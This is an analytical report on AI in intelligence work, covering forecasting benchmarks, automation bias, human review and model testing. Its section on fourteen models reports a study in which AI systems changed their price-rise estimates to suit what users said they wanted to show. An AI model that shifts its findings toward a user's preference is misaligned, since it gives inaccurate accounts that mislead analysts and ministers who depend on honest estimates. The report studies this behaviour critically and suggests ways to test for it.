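A pattern-finding model takes in records such as payments, journeys or calls and returns links and anomalies. It can compare far more combinations than a person can, and some will match by chance. If it tests 1,000 pairs of unrelated indicators and reports every match with a one-in-twenty probability of occurring by chance, it will report about 50 false links. The analyst can test a pattern on records the model hasn't processed, if there are enough of them.

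Mulligan describes an AI model that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory by analysing eye gaze, head position and tiny facial movements. He expects worse results in the field. But suppose the model were still right 98 per cent of the time about both liars and honest agents, and that 50 of an agency's 1,000 agents were lying. It would flag 49 liars and 19 honest agents, so more than a quarter of those it flagged would be innocent. The result would be very useful as a reason to look again at an agent's reporting, but it would be reckless to drop him on that basis, since checking the verdict could take months and the agency might lose a good source in the meantime.

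Proposing alternative hypotheses suits an opaque model better, even though the analyst can't see where the ideas came from. Suppose she gives the model the evidence on the army exercise and asks for six explanations other than an attack. One might be that the general wants to impress a visiting president. She loses a few minutes if the idea is foolish. If it is plausible, she looks for evidence and bases her judgement on what she finds.

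The model may still produce six versions of the same conventional explanation, and a long list can make an analyst feel that she has considered everything. She should write her own list first and use the model's to add to it, because it is hard to think of new explanations after reading several fluent ones.

### Causes and intentions

A model's explanation of why an army is moving, or of what its leaders want, is much harder to check than its claim that the army is moving. The explanation is typically coherent and consistent with all the evidence the model received, but so are several others. The leaders' intentions may never become public. Officials therefore seem right to trust AI more for identifying events than for explaining causes.

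Chi and colleagues tested causal explanation separately from prediction. In one setup, the models searched the articles and also drew a graph of the events that would cause the outcome. The researchers compared each graph with the five events that appeared most important in hindsight. A match required similar wording and a date within seven days. Halfway between a question's opening and its resolution, the models chose the right outcome 64.4 per cent of the time but identified only 9.8 per cent of the key events, or about one event for every two questions. One day before resolution, the figures were 74.7 per cent and 14.4 per cent.

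The matching rule was strict, and AI had built the hindsight graphs, although human annotators reviewed them. The true share was probably higher. But the results show that a model can often predict an outcome without identifying the events that later seem to have caused it. Drawing the graph didn't improve the predictions either, since models that searched without drawing one were right 68.8 per cent of the time. The graphs did carry some information, because correct forecasts tended to include more of the key events and better sources than incorrect ones.

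### How models compare with expert forecasters

Forecasting has far better evidence than the other tasks because researchers can check forecasts against what happens. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs live contests between AI systems and ten of its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The contest therefore gives no real evidence that the professionals were better.

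| Contest | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Professional forecasters still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually, and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Choosing the bots carefully also mattered. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so an agency can't assume that just any AI forecaster it buys will perform like an expert.

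A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading one, from a company called Cassi AI, searches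 for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

The institute acknowledges that the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they also worked largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients. Metaculus's contest is stronger evidence because its professionals compete again each season. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in August that language models were close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. He noted that AI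 agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest.

Good Judgment's other objection, which matters more to intelligence analysts, is that on many ForecastBench questions the AI system receives the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, so it was mostly copying them. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the test's entrants had scored worse than the price they received, and that none had reliably beaten it after allowing for the number of entrants. That included the superforecasters' median forecast. No public market offers a price on what a secret source's report implies about next week's exercise, so an agency has to test a model without such prices to learn how well it forecasts on the agency's own questions.

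Tests on past events can also mislead because information about the answers may leak into them. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several earlier claims that models had matched superforecasters for this reason, since those claims relied on questions whose answers were already known. In tests by Chi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 without search tools answered 69.2 per cent of all questions correctly, but 52.7 per cent of those that opened after its training data ended, so part of the higher score probably came from memory.

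### Whether a forecast is useful without reasons

A model's forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. Calibration means that events given an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose five of an army's 100 exercises turn into attacks. A model that gives every exercise a 5 per cent chance of becoming an attack is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help a commander distinguish an attack from a drill. A better model gives eight exercises a 50 per cent chance, and four of them become attacks. It gives the other 92 about a 1 per cent chance, and one of them does. This model is equally well calibrated, but it shows the commander which exercises are more likely to become attacks. Its Brier score is 0.030, compared with 0.048 for the first model (lower is better).

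Some decisions require only an accurate probability. If moving ships out of a port costs £1 million and would prevent a £20 million loss in an attack, the navy should move them whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 5 per cent. If the model's estimate is 50 per cent, the navy doesn't need to know why. Insurers make this sort of decision all the time, and it would be odd to forbid a navy to do the same.

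Most customers of strategic assessment want more than a probability. A minister who hears that an attack is likely will ask whether to threaten the other government, reassure it or mobilise, and the answer depends on why that government would attack. If its leaders fear being attacked themselves, mobilising could provoke the attack. Even an accurate probability can't help the minister choose between these responses.

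The analyst also needs to know the reasons behind a forecast to combine it with her own evidence. If she thinks the chance is 20 per cent and the model's forecast is 80, the model may have picked up something she overlooked, or it may have counted the blood delivery twice. Averaging the two would give 50 per cent, which neither line of reasoning supports. She should investigate the disagreement by rerunning the model without particular reports and reading those whose removal changes the forecast. Even an unexplained forecast is valuable when used this way, because she relies on it little until she has found evidence she can cite. If she finds none, she has reason to tell her colleagues that a model with a good record gives a different forecast, but not to adopt its number as her judgement.

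### Drafting judgements at the CIA

A drafting model turns notes and reports into prose that looks finished. Even if each sentence is accurate, the draft as a whole may imply more than the evidence supports. The analyst can trace a sentence about a train movement to a report, but no single document can confirm a key judgement, which is the part the customer is most likely to act on.

According to Defense One, Ellis said that the CIA's planned AI "coworkers" would sort material, flag trends, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards and help draft key judgements. Comparing a draft with the standards is a good use of an opaque model because the analyst can check the result. If the model flags a paragraph as unsourced, she can look at that paragraph. Having the model draft the key judgement is riskier, even if she edits it, because she starts from the model's answer. She can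 avoid this by first writing the judgement in one sentence herself, then letting the model improve the wording.

Ellis expects to have the AI coworkers in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, Semafor reported. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, with AI as an "autonomous mission partner". Ellis's remarks, as Defense One reported them, don't make clear whether the agency's first AI-generated report passed on collected information or offered a judgement, so it is hard to tell how demanding the task was. The difference matters because people can compare a digest of foreign broadcasts with the broadcasts, but have no such check on a judgement about a foreign leader's plans.

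### Fourteen models and the answer the user wants

A model that drafts judgements also has to resist hints about what its user wants to hear. In *Intelligence Without Integrity* (February 2026), Allen and Peterson tested whether 14 frontier language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI could do this when analysing data. All the models could write and run code.

Allen and Peterson invented five years of price records for six departments in each of 50 hospitals, 18 of which had gone through a merger. For those 18, they built in gradual price rises that reached about 8 per cent in cardiology, 10 per cent in maternity and 7 per cent in emergency care, with none in the other three departments. By the end, the rises averaged 4.17 per cent across all six. A competent analysis that pooled every department and month would find an average of about 2 per cent. An analyst who ignored the different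 timing of the mergers could easily get the wrong answer.

Each of the 14 models received the same data with three different requests. The neutral request was to determine whether hospitals raised prices after a merger. In the other two, the user wanted to show either that they did or that they did not. Most models answered each request 30 times, but Google's four answered 15 times because they cost more to run. Allen and Peterson then repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 responses. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the models tested, extracted the findings without being told which model or request had produced each response. Its coding closely matched a research assistant's on a set of 46 responses.

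They measured accuracy by how close a model's neutral estimates came to the true effects. They measured its movement under pressure, for each department, as

(neutral estimate − estimate under negative pressure) / neutral estimate

A model that estimated a 4 per cent rise when asked neutrally and 1 per cent when the user hoped for none would have moved by 75 per cent. The models that were most accurate under the neutral request often moved most, and newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable than older ones. The negative request strongly reduced the estimates of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. The positive request generally raised the best models' estimates. The shop data produced the same overall pattern.

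The measure of movement could make accurate models look less stable than they are. It divides by the model's neutral estimate, which for an accurate model is close to zero in the three departments with no price rise, so a tiny change can produce a huge ratio. But the average estimates also moved towards the user's wish, and the best models' combined scores for method and accuracy fell under pressure, so the ratio can't account for the whole result. Fourteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, are still too few to establish a general law.

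Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful assistant could present the findings sympathetically without changing the estimates. This is their reply to the objection that a user who writes "I want to show" is asking for an advocate, and that the models did as they were asked. For intelligence work, their reply is clearly right. A minister is free to argue that an exercise is harmless, but the analyst's estimate of the danger shouldn't change because the minister wants the exercise to be harmless.

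The study matters for PHIA's standard of independence because it shows how an analyst's conclusion could change without anyone ordering her to change it. An official might write, "We need to show our allies that this exercise is a bluff," and the analyst might paste the request into the model to save time. The model could then return a lower estimate with the usual statistics, and she would see no trace of the official's influence. The hints in Young's experiment were more explicit because they named an answer, while here the user only expressed a wish.

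An agency that buys whichever model scores highest on accuracy could also end up with one that is easily swayed. Pressure can sway human analysts too, and Allen and Peterson cite research in which 29 expert teams reached widely different estimates from the same data even without pressure. But a model is easy to test for this. They recommend asking the question neutrally, then with a request to confirm the conclusion, then with a request to refute it. If the model estimates the chance of an attack at 60 per cent in the first case, 80 in the second and 25 in the third, the analyst should not use any of the three figures. Similar answers would suggest that the model resists pressure, though all three could still share another error.

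### Who should make sense of the evidence

Agencies disagree less about using AI to find things than about using it to interpret them. Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, NGA's director, said in May 2026 that AI handles volume, speed and pattern recognition, while people supply critical thinking and context, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). She called the ability to ask "What does this actually mean?" irreplaceable human expertise. She supports using AI, and was also announcing a plan to make NGA an "AI first organization". NGA has said that it receives more data than human analysts can process.

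Martin's September 2026 account of intelligence as delegation complicates this division. By his definition, decision-makers delegate their "sense-making" to an intelligence service along with their senses, so they already act on interpretations that other people made. A minister who accepts an analyst's reading of a foreign cabinet, for example, is relying on the analyst's reasoning.

The better objection to letting a model interpret evidence is therefore that it weakens safeguards, not that it involves delegation. A minister can question an analyst, ask a rival department for its view and hold the service responsible for a bad judgement. Most of these safeguards remain when a model does the sensing, because a person can return to the recording or the image, but they are weaker when it does the sense-making, because the analyst who has to answer the minister's questions may not know why the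 model reached its conclusion.

In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), one retired from the CIA and two working there, propose going much further than Bredenkamp. In their plan, AI begins as a tool, becomes an active collaborator and ends as a strategic partner that monitors events and develops strategies, while people keep oversight and the final decision. They acknowledge that this depends on substantial technical advances, but they offer no test of whether people could oversee such a partner. This is a serious gap, because a person who can't assess the AI's reasoning has only formal control over the decision.

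The distinction between sensing and sense-making is too crude for deciding which tasks to delegate, because the risk also depends on whether anyone checks the output before it is used. An opaque model can safely propose hypotheses, which is sense-making, because the analyst tests each one before relying on it. Counting vehicles is sensing, but an unchecked count could cause a false alarm if it went straight into a warning. An analyst would do better to let the model interpret freely in her private work and to require evidence she can cite before any of its interpretation reaches the minister.

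## Whether analysts catch a model's errors

An analyst who demands evidence before repeating a model's interpretation still has to notice when that evidence is wrong. Most rules for opaque models depend on a human reviewer in this way. To catch an error, she must suspect the output, have a way to check it, find the time to check, and be willing to overrule the model. If she has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each condition, and the chances are independent, she catches about 41 per cent of errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

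*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides it into errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Reviewers can also fail by being too suspicious. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the machine is more reliable.

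### How opacity weakens a review

Errors are hard to notice because a language model writes false statements as fluently as true ones. Even experts who can see the evidence can be misled. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Wrong suggestions reduced the radiologists' accuracy from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

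A model's good record can make reviewers less alert. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites another experiment, in which recruiters with a high-quality AI assessed résumés less carefully than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one, and did worse. An analyst who has checked 200 machine translations without finding a mistake will probably only glance at the next one. A glance is reasonable for a routine message but dangerous if a warning of war depends on the translation.

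If an analyst does suspect an error, she can't check an opaque model the way she would usually check a colleague's work, by following the argument until she finds a weak step. She has to look for evidence outside the model, and for a forecast there may be none until the event.

Checking also takes effort, and people often avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they held a favourable view of AI. An opaque model adds to the work because the analyst doesn't know which of sixty reports to reopen. If her software also lets her accept an output with one click but requires a written paragraph to reject it, she will probably accept too many.

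Even an analyst who thinks the model is wrong may hesitate to say so. Her manager will ask why she disagrees with a system that is usually right, and she can't point to the faulty step. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Accepting the model's answer feels like inaction, so she may expect less blame for an error she let stand than for one she introduced.

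### West Point cadets and wrong advice

The experiment most relevant to national security compared future army officers with the public. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and used the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After most of their answers, they received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

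Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where a printed guide gave people everything they needed to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates in rounds with wrong advice at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

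The cadets also considered how well tested their adviser was, switching nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. An agency would want its analysts to respond to testing as the cadets did.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. That is plausible, but they did not assign the training at random, and the two surveys were three years apart. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole. In the larger, earlier survey that supplied the public sample, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than beginners or the best informed did. A one-day introduction to AI might therefore make analysts trust it more without making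 them better at judging its output.

The experiment did not measure errors of omission, which matter more for an analyst who uses a model to sort reports. Unlike the cadets, who always saw the aircraft, she doesn't see a report that the model left out unless she looks for it.

### Rejecting a model that is right

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. The US Army Research Laboratory reported a milder version of the same behaviour in *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019). That result is old, but people still reject good advice from AI.

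Kahn and colleagues recorded rejection of correct advice in 45.1 per cent of the public's rounds and 44.4 per cent of the cadets', far more often than automation bias. These figures are probably too high. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and their published count is 1,592. But 702 people with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would have had only about 1,560 rounds with AI advice in total. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and the person kept it. More cadets would have had a correct answer to keep, since they scored 77 per cent in practice and the public 52 per cent, so the similar rates don't show that the two groups were equally averse to good advice.

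*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on why people reject advice. In the study, 27 people solved visual puzzles, giving an answer and a confidence rating before they saw the AI's answer. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that a person would adopt a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42 per cent. This is sensible if confidence reflects knowledge, but overconfidence will also lead analysts to resist a good model.

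### Human–AI teams against the better of the two

An agency may assume that a model plus a reviewer must be at least as good as either alone. Usually it isn't. Researchers measure the difference with Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

with a small correction for small samples. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined experiments on people working with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better, with a g of −0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, a random result from the combination would fall below a random result from the better party about 60 per cent of the time.

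The same researchers had found this pattern for older AI systems. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reported that human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, and that teams had losses on decisions but gains when creating content. The larger 2026 analysis makes it unlikely that the loss was limited to older systems.

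The underlying results vary widely, so analysts can't use these averages to predict how a team will do on a particular intelligence task. AI agents found the 420 papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

A reviewer can make a good model worse because she changes some of its right answers as well as its wrong ones. Let e be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. Her review raises accuracy only if

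e × c > (1 − e) × f

In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave people logic questions from an American law-school entrance test, along with answers from a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. The best-performing group corrected 47.5 per cent of the model's errors and rejected 10.8 per cent of its right answers, raising accuracy to 72.5 per cent. If they had reviewed a model that was right 90 per cent of the time at the same rates, they would have corrected about five errors in every 100 questions and introduced about ten, lowering accuracy to 85 per cent. At these rates, review lowers accuracy once the model is right more than about 81 per cent of the time. People might interfere less with a better model, but the recruiters' experience suggests that they would also check less carefully.

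An intelligence agency can't simply drop the reviewer when the model is good, because someone has to answer for the assessment. A missed attack may also be so much worse than a false alarm that it is worth accepting lower overall accuracy to avoid missing one. An analyst who doubts the model's answer can leave it out or state her doubt instead of replacing it. She is most useful where she knows something the model doesn't, such as that the agent behind report 17 has lied before. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks, but they caution that this link may not be causal.

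### Tests with intelligence professionals

Very few published experiments involve working intelligence analysts. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, explains some of the difficulties. Few military staff are free to take part, so a trial may be too small to produce a statistically significant result. Researchers also rarely know what would have happened if the analysts had decided differently.

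In a 2020 test by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, four analysts and a machine-learning system had to determine whether a ship was in American waters. According to Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area* (2020), the analysts used four methods and the machine used two, and all concluded that it was. The agency then removed the ship-tracking feed, which left mostly social media and other open reports. The machine's confidence fell more than the analysts' did.

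Terry Busch, who oversaw the technology, thought the machine had handled the loss better. Analysts' overconfidence would matter for review, because they might override a model that was right to be cautious. But one ship isn't enough to tell whether the analysts or the machine were better calibrated. If the ship was in American waters, the analysts' higher confidence was closer to the truth. The agency would have needed many ships, including some outside American waters, to compare stated confidence with results. The finding was preliminary and predates today's language models. Busch also warned that the agency had seen a machine "retrain itself to error".

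In a later monograph from the National Intelligence University (2023), which trains American intelligence staff, experienced professionals did cognitive tasks more accurately when the AI gave more explainable recommendations. They also said they relied more on those recommendations, but their behaviour showed that they did not. An agency that surveys its analysts about their trust in a tool may therefore learn little about how they use it. People who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

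Experiments on the public may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while the other four all used experts on work that resembled their own. But the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, and wrong suggestions cut their accuracy by at least 35 percentage points.

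### When explanations help and when they persuade

A model's explanations might help a reviewer even if they don't match how the model reached its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on high-school graduates, with 25 people in each group. Each person saw eight difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

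| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments make people more likely to accept an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments, though acceptance of wrong answers rose only slightly. People who read the full reasoning did better, accepting more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Participants rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer,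 although a different model had written it afterwards.

Explanations can also increase confidence without improving judgement. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict a model's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. Adding an explanation left accuracy almost unchanged at 48.8 per cent but made people more confident.

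On the law-school logic questions, by contrast, explanations helped a lot. People who saw only the model's answer scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also saw its explanation scored 72.5 per cent. Explanations also raised the share of the model's errors that people corrected from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent, though over half still went uncorrected.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Trust*, asked 20 volunteers to answer 12 questions about how far one member of a network would trust another. The volunteers' accuracy rose by 28.97 per cent and their confidence by 24.73 per cent when they were given a model's explanations. But people can make an overall gain like this simply by following a model that is usually right, so the result doesn't show that the volunteers would reject a wrong answer, which is what a reviewer has to do.

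The most likely reason for the mixed results is that some explanations give people something they can check. Someone reading a logic question has the whole passage and can check each step of the explanation against it. The high-school graduates couldn't verify an advanced physics argument, so they had to judge whether it sounded right. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about a document by drawing a box around the evidence. In a small test, users could reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones, probably because they could read what was in the box.

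If a model gives a citation that an analyst can open, she can check its claim against the source. If it instead gives three fluent paragraphs on why a general wants a war, she can only judge whether they sound convincing. She would be better off seeing only the estimate and treating it with suspicion.

### Framing, speed and loss of skill

Even a perfect reviewer can check only the output in front of her. Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argued in June 2026 that generative AI influences analysts earlier, by shaping how they frame a problem and which approaches they consider. Suppose an analyst asks a model why an army is holding exercises, and it lists an attack, routine training or a bluff. Every sentence in the output could be accurate, and she could test all three explanations carefully, yet she may never consider that the generals are preparing a coup.

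Pfaff also warns that AI may push analysts towards mainstream interpretations, and that junior staff may lose the exchanges with mentors that teach them to judge evidence. This would weaken review over time, because someone who has never built an assessment from raw reports is less likely to notice where a model's draft is poorly supported.

Pfaff's short research note draws on a theory that thinking is spread across people and their tools, but it includes no experiment with analysts. An agency could test the claim about framing by giving two teams the same reports, showing only one team a model's list of hypotheses at the start, and comparing the range of explanations each team considers. The largest body of research on human–AI teams also lacks evidence on lost skill, since Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates don't establish longer-term effects on learning or skill.

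Edmondson wrote in September 2026 about the pace of digital work. He argues that the pressure on judgement comes from how the platforms are built, not from anyone's intention, and that it weakens analysts' restraint as well as their understanding. He recommends that analysts make their choice of posture explicit. That could mean deciding, before opening the software, whether a question needs a quick or a slow answer.

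Edmondson argues this in an essay, and his claim is hard to test because he expects few immediate errors. An agency would have to follow the same analysts for months or years instead of counting mistakes after each task. The 2,784-person experiment supports a narrower claim, that people correct fewer errors when correcting them takes effort.

### Remedies

The most common suggestion is to have analysts make their own judgment before they see the model's output. Palod and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that design features that force people to think can reduce over-reliance on AI. Judging first is one such feature, but it doesn't fully protect analysts from a model's errors. In Kahn and colleagues' study, all the participants gave their own answers first, and wrong advice still changed some of those answers. Nobody in that study saw the advice first,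 so it can't show how much the order helped. Judging first may also make a confident analyst stick to a wrong answer.

If an analyst records her own judgement before she sees the model's estimate, the agency can later count how often the estimate led her to change a right answer to a wrong one, and how often it led her to correct a wrong one. Forty thousand reports are too many to read first, but she can read a sample and write down one sentence and a probability.

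Forcing a comparison means putting the case against an answer beside the case for it. In Palod and colleagues' study, this was the only format in which people both accepted more right answers and rejected noticeably more wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance. The method takes little enough effort to be worth using anyway, provided the analyst remembers that a model can also write a persuasive case against a correct answer.

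Using several models, as Pfaff recommends, also lets the analyst compare their answers. Suppose two models each get 10 out of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they will on average disagree on 18 questions and both be wrong on one. If they share six errors, they will disagree on only eight. Analysts can therefore use disagreements to decide which answers to check, but agreement is much less reassuring if the models make the same mistakes. Palod and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources or inconsistencies.

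Cohen and colleagues also calculated how often people would have been right on the second set of visual puzzles if they had deferred to the AI whenever the answer it rated most likely was well ahead of the runner-up, and otherwise kept their own answer. This rule would have been right 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for people who saw the AI's probabilities and decided for themselves. The calculation was done afterwards on existing answers, so the rule still needs a proper trial. It would also fail if the model rated a wrong answer far above the others, as it might when an adversary is trying to deceive it.

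None of these studies tested whether regular practice without AI preserves an analyst's skill. The argument for it is still strong, because the other remedies depend on reviewers who can do the work themselves. An agency could give each analyst a few cases a month without the model, preferably old ones with known outcomes, and track the scores. If the scores fell, the agency would know that its human check was weakening before analysts missed a real error.

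## Testing and approving a model for a particular question

An agency can test a model, like an analyst, on old cases with known outcomes. It can count the model's errors without knowing how the model reached its answers, so it can test a black-box model as thoroughly as an explainable one. But the test cases have to resemble the analyst's question. A high score on a public benchmark doesn't show how well the model handles radio intercepts from a particular army.

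### Past cases and error rates

The testers start by writing down the exact question and collecting past cases that resemble it. For the army exercise, they would use earlier exercises by this army and similar ones. They need to include the many that ended without war, because a model that always predicted war would get a perfect score on a set containing only wars. For each case, they give the model only the reports that existed on the date of the prediction. They should test a language model on cases from after its training data ended, since it may otherwise repeat an outcome from that data. Someone other than the vendor should choose the cases before seeing any results.

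For a sorting model, the testers also need messages that they know to be relevant, and the agency's files can mislead them. If they treat a message as relevant only when the old keyword search found it, the test will record a false positive whenever the model finds a relevant message that the search missed, even though the agency bought the model to find such messages. It is better to use cases where investigators later read everything.

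False positives are easier to measure because nearly every message in an ordinary collection is irrelevant. The testers can run the model on 20,000 random messages, read the hundred or so it flags, and assume the rest are irrelevant. This takes less than two hours.

The test sample has to be large. In the earlier example of a million messages, the model lost its advantage over a keyword search at a false-positive rate of about 1.1 per cent. If a test on 1,000 irrelevant messages produces five false alarms, the measured rate is 0.5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence range for the true rate is about 0.16 to 1.16 per cent. (Ranges calculated this way include the true rate in at least 95 tests out of 100.) Because the range includes 1.1 per cent, the test can't show whether the model beats the search. A test on 20,000 irrelevant messages that produced 100 false alarms would narrow the range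 to between 0.41 and 0.61 per cent.

Precision depends on how common relevant items are, so precision measured in a test doesn't carry over to real work. The model in the example would have a precision of over 99 per cent on a test set of 200 relevant and 200 irrelevant messages, but its precision on the million messages was 3.5 per cent. An analyst should therefore ask for recall and the false-positive rate, and work out the precision for her own material. Hughes and colleagues say that analysts should expect to see error rates, or precision and recall at different thresholds, along with where the model and its training data came from.

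### Calibration and the choice of threshold

If a model gives probabilities, the testers also have to check its calibration. They group past cases by the model's estimate and count how often the event happened in each group. In this invented example, the model estimated the chance that troops would stay in the field after an exercise was due to end.

| Model's estimate | Past exercises | Exercises after which troops stayed | Share |
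|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| 30% | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| 50% | 30 | 13 | 43% |
| 80% | 20 | 11 | 55% |

The model's low estimates are about right, but its highest, 80 per cent, is much too high. Troops stayed in only 11 of the 20 cases in the bottom row. Twenty cases is a small sample, but if troops really stayed 80 per cent of the time, only about one such test in a hundred would find them staying in 11 or fewer. An analyst who gets an estimate of 80 per cent on this question should treat it as closer to 55, with a range of 32 to 77. If the bottom row had contained only five cases and troops had stayed in three, the range would have been 15 to 95 per cent, which is too wide to be of much use.

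The agency can adjust the estimates with a formula if it checks the formula on cases it didn't use to create it. It can't apply the same formula to the chance of an attack, a different and much rarer event, because a model that is well calibrated for one event could be badly wrong about the other.

A sorting model usually gives each message a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the lowest score at which an analyst will see the message. The next table compares four thresholds for the million messages, 200 of which are relevant. The last column shows how many more messages the analysts must read to find each additional relevant one, compared with the row above.

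| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Messages flagged | Extra reading per extra relevant message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.04% | 520 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 0.2% | 2,160 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.5% | 5,180 | 151 |
| 0.3 | 96% | 2% | 20,190 | 1,250 |

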